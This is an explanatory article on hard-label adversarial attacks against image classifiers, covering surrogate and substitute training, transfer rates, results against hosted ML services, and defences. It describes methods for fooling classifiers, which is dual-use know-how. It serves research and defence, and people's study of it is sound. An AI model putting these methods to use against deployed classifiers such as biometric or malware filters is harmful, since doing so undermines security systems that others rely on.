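# Surrogate-model transfer attacks on classifiers that reveal only labels, and why they were found impractical

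## What is a hard-label attack, and what is a surrogate model?

In a hard-label attack, the attacker tries to make a machine-learning classifier err while seeing only the class it assigns to each input, not the numbers behind that class. The attacker changes the input, usually an image, so slightly that a person would still recognise it but the classifier gets it wrong. The class alone gives little guidance about which change to try, so attackers often work on a surrogate, a model they hold on their own machine, and hope that inputs that mislead the surrogate will also mislead the target, the classifier under attack. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, published the first general method for training the surrogate on labels obtained from the target. It worked on handwritten digits and traffic signs. Later researchers found that inputs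 made on local models often fail against larger, hardened or commercial classifiers. Attackers who see only labels have largely moved to query-based attacks, which search for a misleading input by querying the target repeatedly.

### Scores, labels and small changes

A classifier takes an input $x$ (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and computes a score for every class on its list. The scores are usually probabilities that add up to one. If $Z_i(x)$ is the score of class $i$, the hard label is the class with the highest score:

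$$f(x) = \arg\max_i Z_i(x).$$

Suppose a traffic-sign classifier computes 0.62 for "stop", 0.35 for "yield" and 0.03 for everything else. The hard label is "stop". The label would be the same if the classifier computed 0.99 for "stop", or 0.40 for "stop" and 0.39 for "yield", so someone who receives only the label cannot tell these cases apart.

An adversarial example is an altered input $x^* = x + \delta$ that the classifier $f$ gets wrong, although a person would still assign it to the correct class $y$. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong class, so that $f(x^*) \neq y$. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class $t$ in advance and wants $f(x^*) = t$. For example, an untargeted attack on an image of a stop sign succeeds if the classifier labels it as anything else, while a targeted attack might need the label to be "yield sign". Targeted attacks are generally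 much harder.

To make "slightly" precise, most researchers choose a norm of the change $\delta$ and set a limit $\varepsilon$ on it, called the perturbation budget. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $L_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank the same changes differently. For example, images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are 28 by 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an $L_\infty$ norm of 0.1 and an $L_2$ norm of $\sqrt{784 \times 0.1^2} = 2.8$. Shifting only one pixel by 0.5 makes both norms 0.5. A budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in $L_\infty$ therefore allows only the first change, while a budget of $\varepsilon = 1$ in $L_2$ allows only the second.

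The budget is a crude stand-in for human perception. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) allowed an $L_\infty$ change of 0.25 on MNIST because each pixel is in effect either ink or no ink, and people can easily read the altered digits. For a photograph, they showed a change of only 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Work on photographs now usually gives the budget as a fraction of 255, the maximum value of an 8-bit pixel, so a budget of 4/255 lets each value change by up to four steps.

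### What the attacker may see

An attacker who has the target's parameters can compute anything about it. Researchers call this white-box access, and any lesser access black-box. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorts them by what the target returns. Some attackers can query the target and receive the scores of all classes. Others receive scores for only the few likeliest classes, which makes sense for a service with tens of thousands of possible labels. Under hard-label access, the attacker still chooses the queries but receives only one class for each, as from a face-recognition tool that reports match or no match. With the most restricted access, the attacker cannot query the target at all and has only one attempt with the final input. For example, someone who sends malware to a stranger's computer cannot test it on the stranger's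 filter first.

Researchers disagree about how common hard-label access is in practice. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, wrote that real applications rarely expose scores, and *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) makes the same claim about cloud vision services and biometric recognisers. Suya and colleagues think that most commercial services return a few scores. The question matters less to defenders than to attackers. An attacker who receives scores can ignore them, so a hard-label attack that works against one kind of service also works against the other, but an attacker would be foolish not to use the scores.

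In the hard-label setting described in *GuidedRay* (2026), the attacker has a perturbation budget, a maximum number of queries and a wrong class to aim for, but knows nothing about the target model's architecture, parameters, scores or training data. The attacker starts with at least one genuine image that the target model already assigns to the chosen class. Such an image is normally easy to get, since any clear photograph of the right object will usually work.

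### Why a label gives no direction

The standard white-box attacks all start from a loss, a number $L(x, y)$ that grows as the score of the correct class falls. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists, pixel by pixel, how quickly the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. A network's owner can compute the whole list in one backward pass through the network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses it once:

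$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

Every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. The formula ignores the size of each gradient entry because an $L_\infty$ budget lets every pixel move by $\varepsilon$ regardless of the others. These small changes add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, which is about 3.9 for 784 pixels, weights of average size 0.05 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the method made a simple digit classifier misclassify 99.9% of the altered MNIST test images.

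Deep networks are only roughly linear, so a gradient computed at the original image becomes unreliable after a long step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps of size $\alpha$ instead, and computes the gradient afresh before each one:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^k + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^k, y)\big)\Big).$$

If a step takes the image outside the budget, the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves it back inside. For $L_\infty$, this means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. In a targeted attack, the attacker steps downhill on the loss for the chosen class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started each run from a random point inside the budget. When they restarted PGD 100,000 times around single images, the final losses were close together,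 and they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. PGD has since become the standard attack for testing models and for training robust ones, which learn from adversarial examples so that small changes mislead them less often.

Neither formula helps an attacker who has only labels. If brightening one pixel of the stop sign lowers its score from 0.62 to 0.619, an attacker who sees scores notices the drop and can estimate the gradient by repeating the test in many directions, without ever seeing a parameter, while an attacker who sees only labels gets "stop" both times. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) describes the loss computed from labels instead of scores as a step function, flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps where the label changes. The gradient is zero on the flat parts, so FGSM returns the original image.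 Labels carry information about direction only near the decision boundary, the surface in the space of inputs that separates one class from another, so query-based attacks search there.

### Two ways to get a surrogate

A surrogate is a model whose parameters the attacker has in full, so the attacker can use its gradient in place of the target's, which is unavailable. The attacker runs FGSM or PGD on the surrogate and sends the result to the target. This works only to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes, which researchers call transferability.

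One way to obtain a surrogate is to copy the target. The attacker submits inputs, records the label returned for each, and trains a local model on the pairs. One label reveals almost nothing about the target's slope at that input, but thousands of labels from well-chosen inputs show roughly where its boundaries lie, and the attacker can compute the local model's gradient at any input. Papernot and colleagues called such a model a substitute. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, explained that the attacker can choose queries that locate the target's boundary, so training pushes the two models towards agreement and the attacker doesn't have to rely on luck. However, the attacker must make a large batch of queries before producing the first adversarial example. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) still uses this approach, training a smaller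 model to imitate the target and then attacking the smaller model.

The other way to get a surrogate is to use a model trained independently of the target on similar data. This needs no queries, so it is available even to an attacker who gets only one attempt. The attacker does need either training data or a model that someone else has trained. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues considered the need for data the main weakness of this approach, because few attackers could collect and label tens of thousands of examples. Free pretrained models have since removed most of that work for ordinary photographs. Suya and colleagues caution that this may not hold in other fields, particularly security-critical ones, and that an attacker who downloads a model trained on data much like the target's is implicitly relying on knowledge of that data.

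An experiment with pretrained networks tests whether independently trained models share mistakes, not whether an attacker can copy a target through its labels, so a bad result for one approach does not prove that the other fails. Many authors use "substitute" for both kinds of model. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020), for instance, uses it for a ready-made network that was not trained on the target's answers.

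### Counting what transfers

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on a surrogate that also succeed on the target. According to Kurakin and colleagues, it can range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors. It also depends on which examples are counted in the denominator.

In a hypothetical experiment, an attacker uses a surrogate to alter 1,000 images, and the surrogate misclassifies 600 of the altered images. The target misclassifies 340 of the 1,000, including 100 that it had already misclassified before they were altered. Of the 600 images that the surrogate misclassifies, the target also misclassifies 270.

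| What one counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Target errors among all altered images | 340 / 1,000 | 34% |
| New errors among images the target first got right | 240 / 900 | 27% |
| Errors of both models among all altered images | 270 / 1,000 | 27% |
| Target errors among images that misled the surrogate | 270 / 600 | 45% |

All four are in use. Papernot and colleagues divided by all the images they had crafted. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) leaves out images that the target misclassified before the attack, so that those errors are not counted as successes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) requires both models to err. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, divide by the examples that misled the surrogate, although the survey's glossary defines the rate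 over images in general. *LOTOS* (2024) gives the best argument for dividing by the examples that misled the surrogate, which is that a count of joint errors also varies with the accuracy of the two models and the strength of the attack on the surrogate, neither of which is transfer.

The relevant rate depends on what the attacker needs. An attacker for whom any misleading image will do can test candidates on the surrogate and send only those that fool it, so the 45% rate applies. An attacker who needs one particular image to get through can't discard it, and should use the rate over all images. The two rates are nearly equal when the attack almost always fools the surrogate, as PGD does on an ordinary undefended network. They differ more when the attack is weak or the surrogate is itself a robust model.

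The effect can be large in real data. Goodfellow and colleagues took adversarial examples that had misled one digit classifier and measured how often two other models gave the same wrong answer. The rates were 54.6% and 16.0%. When they counted, for each model, only the examples it also misclassified, the rates rose to 84.6% and 54.3%.

The success rate depends even more on the attacker's goal. Inkawhich and colleagues used targeted PGD to transfer attacks between standard networks for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and counted only images that both networks had originally classified correctly. The target network misclassified 20% to 23% of the altered images, which counts as success if the attacker wants any error, but it assigned the attacker's chosen class to only 0.3% to 0.6% of them.

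Their budget was 16/255 in $L_\infty$, which is a common choice. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object to untargeted tests at that size because such a large change can damage the image enough to fool many classifiers, so a high transfer rate may not show that the two models share a weakness. They use 4/255 for their main untargeted test. When they compare targets of unequal robustness, they also divide the transfer rate by the success rate of a white-box attack on the same target, since a classifier that withstands PGD on its own gradients will probably withstand most attacks computed from another model's gradients.

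## How did the first attack turn labels into a substitute model, and what did it achieve?

Papernot and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees only the labels the target classifier predicts and starts with about a hundred images of the kind the classifier handles. Because the attacker starts with so few, most of the method is about choosing which images to send as queries.

### Building the substitute

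The attack runs in a loop:

1. Collect a small seed set $S_0$. For a digit classifier, ten images of each digit are enough.
2. Choose an architecture for the substitute $F$. The attacker knows that the target takes an image and returns a digit, so a convolutional network, the usual design for images at the time, is a sensible guess.
3. Send every new image $x$ to the target and record the label, written $\tilde{O}(x)$. (The $O$ stands for "oracle", the paper's word for the target.)
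4. Train $F$ from scratch on all the images and labels collected so far.
5. Make an altered copy of every image in the set, add the copies to the set, and go back to step 3.

After a few rounds, the attacker stops, runs FGSM on the substitute, and sends the resulting images to the target.

Step 5 is the new part. Papernot and colleagues called it Jacobian-based dataset augmentation:

$$S_{\rho+1} = \{x + \lambda \cdot \operatorname{sgn}(J_F[\tilde{O}(x)]) : x \in S_\rho\} \cup S_\rho.$$

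Here $\rho$ is the round number and $\lambda$ is the step size. $J_F$ is the Jacobian of the substitute at $x$, a table with one row for each class and one column for each pixel. Each entry is the rate at which that class's score changes as that pixel gets brighter. The attacker takes the row for the label the target returned, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel by $\lambda$ in the direction of its sign. The old images stay in the set, so it doubles each round.

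Suppose an image had only two pixels, with values 0.5 and 0.3, and the target labelled it "7". If the substitute's score for "7" rises with the first pixel and falls with the second, the signs are $+1$ and $-1$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the new image is (0.6, 0.2), and the attacker asks the target to label it. If the label is still "7", the target's region for "7" probably extends at least that far. If the label is different, a boundary runs between the two images, and the next round of training pushes the substitute's boundary towards the same place. The reasoning is that a model needs more examples in directions where its output changes quickly, so the attacker should choose queries in those directions.

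Taken literally, a positive step in the formula raises the score of the class that the target has just named, which oddly moves the image deeper into that class instead of towards its edge. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), which rebuilt the attack, describes the step using the gradient of the loss. This reverses all the signs, so each new image is an FGSM adversarial example for the current substitute. The choice matters less than it might seem, because a refinement from later in 2016 alternates between the two directions.

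*Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), which reviews 44 papers on copying image classifiers, found that this method of querying the target with adversarial examples made on the substitute is still the most common way to improve the training data.

### Why random queries do not work

There are $256^{784}$ possible images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 grey levels, so an attacker can query the classifier on only a tiny sample of them.

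Papernot and colleagues tried using random Gaussian noise as the sample. The substitutes did not learn from the labels, probably because noise looks nothing like the inputs the target normally receives. A digit classifier has to assign noise to one of its ten classes, but the way it does so has little to do with the boundary between a 3 and an 8.

A later experiment fits this explanation. Juuti and colleagues tested an older copying method by Tramèr and colleagues, which starts with random points and then looks for more points near the substitute's boundaries. They gave it 102,400 queries to a digit classifier and access to the full probabilities. Its copy matched the target on random images better than any other copy in the comparison, but its agreement score on real digits was 6.3%, no better than guessing. Papernot and colleagues' method scored 95.1% on real digits with the same number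 of queries, using only the labels and 100 real digits as seeds. Nearly all of its queries were also synthetic, but each was a few small steps away from a real digit.

### How many labels the attack needs

The attacker has to query only the new images in each round, so the total number of queries equals the size of the final set. Doubling 100 seeds six times takes $100 \times 2^6 = 6{,}400$ queries. Four more rounds would bring the total to 102,400.

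Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, slowed this growth with reservoir sampling, a standard way to draw a fixed number of items at random from a list. The attacker doubles the set as before for the first $\sigma$ rounds. In every later round, the attacker alters only $\kappa$ images from the set. To choose them, the attacker fills $\kappa$ places with the first $\kappa$ images and then goes through the rest in order. Each later image replaces one of the chosen images with a probability that shrinks as the list goes on, so that in the end every image has had the same chance. Starting from $n$ seeds, the total number of queries after $\rho$ rounds is

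$$n \cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa(\rho - \sigma).$$

With $n = 100$, $\sigma = 3$, $\kappa = 400$ and $\rho = 6$, this is $800 + 1{,}200 = 2{,}000$.

| Rounds | Queries with doubling only | Queries with reservoir sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 800 | 800 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 3,600 |

The same paper introduced the alternating step, which flips the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds. When the substitute and the target were both neural networks, they gave the same label to 78.01% of MNIST test images with a constant step and 89.28% with an alternating one. Adding reservoir sampling lowered the alternating step's figure to 82.90%, which was still better than the original method and took far fewer queries. Juuti and colleagues illustrated the problem with the constant step on a toy task with three classes. If the substitute changes little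 between rounds, the new images start to coincide with earlier ones, and the target's labels for them add no information.

These query counts are small by the standards of the field. Tramèr and colleagues had needed 108,200 queries to recover the 2,225 parameters of a network with one small hidden layer. Papernot and colleagues could manage with 2,000 because they wanted only a model with similar boundaries, not the parameters themselves. The queries are also cheap. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) quote a price of at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one commercial image classifier, after the first 2,500. At that price, 6,400 labels would cost about nine dollars.

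Detection may be a bigger problem for the attacker than the price of the queries. Each synthetic image lies at a fixed distance from an earlier one, while the distances between ordinary customers' images roughly follow a bell curve. Juuti and colleagues built a detector based on this difference. It detected the attack on the digit classifier after 120 queries, 20 of which came after the seeds had run out. On a traffic-sign classifier, it did so after 430, as soon as the seeds had run out. They estimated that an attacker who knew how the detector worked would have to hide 1,600 attack queries among at least 14,000 dummy ones. Papernot and colleagues suggested avoiding detection by spreading the queries over many colluding users.

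### Digits and traffic signs

The main test was against MetaMind, a startup that trained neural networks on its customers' data and returned only labels. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST training images. About 36 hours later, they had a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, but they didn't know its architecture or how MetaMind had trained it. They considered this lack of knowledge essential, since earlier experimenters had known what they were attacking.

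They then acted as the attacker, using two seed sets. One contained 150 images from the MNIST test set, 100 for training the substitute and 50 for checking it. The other contained 100 digits they wrote by hand on a laptop trackpad, to rule out the possibility that the attack works only because MNIST's test images resemble its training images. After six rounds with $\lambda = 0.1$, they used FGSM on each substitute to alter the 10,000 MNIST test images.

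| | MNIST seeds | Handwritten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute's accuracy before augmentation | 24.86% | 18.70% |
| Substitute's accuracy after six rounds | 81.20% | 67.00% |
| Altered images that MetaMind misclassified, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | 84.24% | 78.72% |

MetaMind's classifier got about 5% of the digits wrong before they were altered. Excluding those digits would lower the rates in the last row by about one percentage point.

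The result from the handwritten seeds is more impressive. That substitute misclassified a third of ordinary digits, yet its transfer rate was within six percentage points of the other substitute's. Papernot and colleagues concluded that an attacker should not worry much about the substitute's accuracy, as long as its decision boundaries are in roughly the right places.

The attacker could not choose which wrong label the classifier returned. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, MetaMind's classifier labelled 89% of the altered 3s as 8s, and as $\varepsilon$ grew, it labelled most images of any digit as 4s or 8s. Papernot and colleagues suggested that altered images might share some feature of an 8, such as a large number of white pixels.

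For traffic signs, the researchers trained the target themselves on 35,000 images of 43 types of sign from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). They built three substitutes using seeds from the benchmark's test set, two with 1,000 seeds and one with 500. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the altered images misled the substitutes more than 98% of the time and the target 64.24% to 69.03% of the time. The substitute with 500 seeds was the least accurate, at 60.12% against 71.42%, yet its images transferred at least as well as the others'.

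This test is weaker evidence than the test on MetaMind. The researchers knew the target's architecture because they had chosen it. They also needed many more queries. Doubling 1,000 seeds six times makes 64,000, nearly twice the number of images in the target's training set. Juuti and colleagues also point out that GTSRB contains up to 30 photographs of the same physical sign, taken as a car drives towards it, and that the original test did not keep the photographs of each sign together when splitting the data. Some of the altered images may therefore have shown signs for which the attacker already had a label. The value of $\varepsilon$ is also hard to compare with the one for digits, because the researchers had rescaled the photographs by their standard deviation. A change of 0.3 was therefore probably smaller than 0.3 of the full brightness range.

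When Juuti and colleagues repeated the experiment with different physical signs on each side, the substitute was a very poor copy, with an agreement score of 16.9% after 110,880 queries. *MAZE* (2020) also reports a poor result on this benchmark, with a copy only 0.13 times as accurate as its target. But a substitute that is nearly useless for classifying traffic signs can still help an attacker find pixel changes that fool the target. Juuti and colleagues used the 16.9% copy to make targeted adversarial examples, and 41.1% of them got the chosen label from the target. When they tuned the training better, the agreement score was still only 39.6%, but every untargeted example succeeded.

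### Amazon, Google and other kinds of model

MetaMind advertised deep learning, so Papernot and colleagues knew the target was a neural network. In the follow-up paper, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow attacked two services that did not advertise their model type, Amazon Machine Learning and Google's Cloud Prediction API. They uploaded MNIST to both with default settings, and each service produced a classifier with about 92% accuracy. Amazon's also returned confidence values, which the researchers discarded so that the attack used only labels.

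They started from 100 MNIST test images and trained two kinds of substitute, a neural network and a logistic regression. Logistic regression is a much simpler model that computes a weighted sum of the pixels for each class and turns the sums into probabilities. The table gives the share of 10,000 altered test images that each service misclassified at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. For the 2,000-query row, they used both reservoir sampling and the alternating step.

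| Queries | Amazon, network substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, network substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The figures that people usually quote, 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google, come from the logistic substitutes after only 800 queries.

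The simpler substitute probably did so well against Amazon because the attacker had happened to guess the right kind of model. Amazon's documentation says that the service trains a logistic regression, and FGSM works especially well on linear models. Google had not disclosed its method, but the researchers suspected that it was also simple, partly because they tried to harden the model and failed. They added their adversarial examples to the training data and had Google train a new classifier, which still misclassified 94.2% of the examples from a fresh network substitute after three rounds and 100% after six.

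The follow-up also covered targets with no gradient, such as decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single pixels, so its output jumps from one class to another. The attack doesn't need the target's gradient, because the attacker differentiates only the substitute. With both refinements, network substitutes matched between 77% and 83% of the labels from four kinds of target: another network, a logistic regression, a support vector machine (which separates classes with the widest possible margin) and a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the label of the most similar training image). They matched only about 48% of the labels from a decision tree. Support vector machines made bad substitutes. One matched 79.80% of the labels from another support vector machine, but only about 12% of those from a network or a logistic regression, when random guessing among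 ten digits would match 10%.

In a separate experiment without any queries, the authors trained one model of each kind on MNIST and tested how well adversarial examples passed between them. This required new ways to attack the models that FGSM cannot handle. For a linear support vector machine, they moved the image a distance $\varepsilon$ straight towards the boundary of its class:

$$x^* = x - \varepsilon \cdot \frac{w_k}{\lVert w_k \rVert},$$

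where $w_k$ holds the model's weights for the correct class $k$. For a decision tree, they looked for a nearby branch that ends in a different class and changed only the pixels whose answers lead there. Examples made on a logistic regression misled the support vector machine 91.43% of the time and the decision tree 87.42% of the time. The neural network was the hardest to fool. Depending on where the examples came from, it misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of them. A vote among all five models did not offer much protection either, since examples from the logistic regression misled it 44.14% of the time.

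The title of the follow-up describes an attack on machine learning in general, and the results support that for MNIST. They also suggest that the very high rates on Amazon are better evidence about logistic regression than about the networks that most image services have used since.

### Architecture, step size and ε

To find out which of the attacker's choices matter, Papernot and colleagues ran tests on their own digit classifier, which had 99.50% accuracy, to avoid overloading MetaMind with queries. They trained nine substitutes with different types, numbers and sizes of layers and attacked at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. The transfer rates ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%. They concluded that the architecture has a limited effect, but a gap of 32 points seems too large to call limited. The substitute with the same architecture as the target had the highest rate, and the networks without convolutional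 layers had the three lowest. Apart from that, the number and size of the layers did not matter much.

Juuti and colleagues found that mismatched architectures had a stronger effect. They built digit classifiers with one to five layers and used each as both target and substitute. Of the 20 pairs with different architectures, 19 had lower transfer rates than the matching pair for the same target, in some cases by more than 80%. The target's complexity also mattered. When the architectures matched, the transfer rate was 99.4% for one-layer targets and 15.5% for five-layer targets.

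Across the nine pairs of figures that Papernot and colleagues report, a substitute's accuracy and its transfer rate have a correlation of about 0.88, although they saw no apparent correlation. Much of it comes from the networks without convolutional layers, which did badly on both measures, and from the copy of the target's architecture, which did best on both. There is no clear relation among the other five substitutes. Accuracy is perhaps best read as only a rough sign of whether the attacker has picked a suitable type of network. Papernot and colleagues found a more direct clue in the gradients, whose signs agreed between substitute and target more often than expected by chance.

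The step size $\lambda$ barely affected the substitute's accuracy, but large steps lowered the transfer rate. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the rate was 22.35% with $\lambda = 0.1$, the value used in all the main tests, and about half that with $\lambda = 0.3$.

Both rates are far below the 84.24% on MetaMind, although $\varepsilon$ was only slightly smaller. The targets were different, so we can't attribute the whole gap to $\varepsilon$. But on the authors' own target, the same architecture went from 22.35% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ to 75.74% at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, so the result depends heavily on how much change is allowed. Raising $\varepsilon$ above 0.4 added little.

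A different kind of alteration changes a few pixels completely and leaves the rest alone. When it changed 7.14% of the pixels, 14.70% of the images transferred on average, and when it changed 28.57% of them, 55.53% did. For the same total amount of change, it worked about as well as FGSM but took longer to compute.

Juuti and colleagues independently repeated the attack on MNIST, using $\varepsilon = 64/255$ (about 0.25) and local targets trained to 98% accuracy. After 102,400 queries, the original method with FGSM had a transfer rate of 24.4%, close to the 22.35% that Papernot and colleagues had measured on their own target. Random changes of the same size caused errors in 7.5% of cases, so about a third of the apparent success could be achieved without a substitute.

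However, FGSM understates how well the substitute works. When Juuti and colleagues replaced it with a version that takes 11 smaller steps, the rate rose to 57.4%. Instead of using the original recipe's fixed learning rate and ten passes over the data in each round, they then chose the training settings by cross-validation, which means testing each candidate on seeds held back from training. They also made the synthetic images by stepping towards randomly chosen classes. Together these changes raised the rate to 87.7%.

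They also measured what the attacker loses by seeing only labels. With 50 real images per digit and no synthetic ones, the transfer rate was 48% with labels and 65% with full probabilities. But the probabilities improved the substitute's agreement with the target by at most three points. Labels are apparently enough for the substitute to learn the target's answers, but the probabilities carry extra information about how the target's output changes with its input, which an attack uses.

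### A target that had seen adversarial examples

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack against two defences. One was defensive distillation, which trains a network so that its gradients nearly vanish around the training images. FGSM then fails even for an attacker who has the parameters, because the gradients no longer show how to change an image to fool the network. The substitute learns only from the labels, so its gradients do not vanish, and the attack worked at every strength of distillation they tried. They called this type of defence gradient masking, because it hides the gradients an attacker would use to find adversarial examples but leaves the network vulnerable to those examples.

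The other defence was adversarial training. Google's service did not allow them to do it properly, so they trained a local target on fresh FGSM examples after every batch of ordinary ones. The table gives the share of FGSM examples that this target misclassified, for each model used to make them.

| $\varepsilon$ in training | $\varepsilon$ in the attack | Made on the target itself | Made on the substitute |
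|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

In the first two rows, the attack through the substitute does better than the attack with full access to the target. This would make no sense if the target were really resistant, but it fits the idea that training at $\varepsilon = 0.15$ had mostly masked the gradient. When the target had trained on changes as large as the attacker's ($\varepsilon = 0.3$), the same attack that had fooled MetaMind's classifier 84% of the time succeeded with only 1.31% of the digit images, even though 93.55% of them misled the substitute. The paper concludes that defending against changes of a realistic size is more promising than defending against tiny ones.

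### What the hosted models had learned from

All three companies ran their models on their own servers and kept the details private, so these were real black boxes. But nobody relied on these models as products. The attackers had supplied MNIST as the training data, and each service had automatically fitted a model to it. The models' accuracy of 92% to 95% is poor for MNIST, on which the attackers' own network reached 99.50%.

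Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that the Google result is easy to misread because Google had two services with similar names. The Prediction API, which Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow attacked, was a tool for customers who wanted to train a model on their own data. Cloud Vision is a classifier that Google trained on a large collection of its own images and that customers use as it is. It has thousands of labels, and Google has not published the full list, so an attacker can't begin with ten examples of each class. The 88.94% result therefore doesn't show that the attack would work on Cloud Vision, and Ilyas and colleagues add that transfer is harder for models trained on large datasets.

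The perturbations were also large. A limit of $\varepsilon = 0.3$ lets each pixel change by up to 76 of its 255 steps, almost five times the 16/255 that is common for photographs. Papernot and colleagues pointed out that people can still read digits altered this much. But the limit is not far from $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where the task becomes trivial because an attacker could turn every image into the same flat grey without consulting any model.

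Finally, these tests counted any wrong class as a success. When Juuti and colleagues required a particular wrong digit, the original method with FGSM succeeded 8.3% of the time, and the best of the standard alternatives reached 17.0%. Their improved training raised the targeted rate to 39.3%, again with more than 100,000 queries to a small digit classifier. Later researchers have mostly used similar data. The copying attacks listed in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) rely largely on MNIST, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes.

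## Why would an input that fools one model fool another?

An adversarial example made on a surrogate transfers if the same change also moves the input across one of the target's decision boundaries. Whether it does depends on how far the input is from the target's boundary and how much of the change points towards it. Since the attacker follows the surrogate's gradient, the change points towards the target's boundary only to the extent that the two models' gradients agree.

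### A linear example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the surrogate and the target are both linear models with two classes. Each computes a weighted sum of 100 inputs, and every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. The target classifies the original input correctly with a margin of 1, so its score must fall by more than 1 before the label changes. The attacker runs FGSM on the surrogate with $\varepsilon = 0.3$.

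On the surrogate, each of the 100 changes lowers the score by $0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.03$, which makes 3 in total. On the target, a change lowers the score by 0.03 if the two models' weights for that input have the same sign, and raises it by 0.03 if they don't. If the signs agree on a fraction $a$ of the inputs, the target's score falls by

$$3a - 3(1 - a) = 3(2a - 1).$$

This is greater than 1 only if $a$ is greater than 2/3. If the signs agree on 60% of the inputs, the score falls by 0.6 and the label stays the same. At 70%, it falls by 1.2 and the label changes. The surrogate's score falls by 3 either way, so the attacker can't tell from success on the surrogate which case applies.

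The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, and in this example $2a - 1$ is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Researchers call this agreement gradient alignment. The attack works here only if the cosine is above 1/3.

### Why nearly perpendicular gradients can be enough

The example requires such a high cosine only because it has so few inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and all their entries are the same size, about 0.0026. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, FGSM moves the surrogate's score by $0.05 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 19.4$. If the cosine is only 0.05, which means the signs agree on 52.5% of the inputs, the target's score moves by about 0.97, almost enough to cross a margin of 1. Random noise of the same size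 would typically move the score by about 0.05, so the attack moves it about 19 times as far.

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2014 that adversarial examples transfer because models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so the same direction harms all of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this on five ImageNet networks in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016). Averaged over 100 photographs, the cosines between the networks' gradients were between 0.01 and 0.04, which they described as almost orthogonal. Most of their untargeted examples still transferred, but the changes were large, with a root mean square of about 23 of 255 brightness steps per pixel. When they used changes of little more than one step, every image still fooled the surrogate, but the other networks classified 84% to 100% of them correctly. These results are what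 one would expect if the changes move the target's score by only a small fraction of the amount they move the surrogate's.

The linear arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because a real network's gradient changes as the input moves. Liu and colleagues took a photograph of an anemone fish, moved it along one network's gradient and along a random perpendicular direction, and mapped the labels that all five networks gave. The regions with the correct label had similar outlines in all five. They were narrower along the gradient than along the random direction, even when the image was moved against the gradient, which should at first have made the correct class more likely. One network's correct region also had a small hole that the others lacked, so an adversarial example inside it would fool only that network. This is only one photograph, but it suggests that boundaries can lie close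 together even when the gradients at the starting point have little in common.

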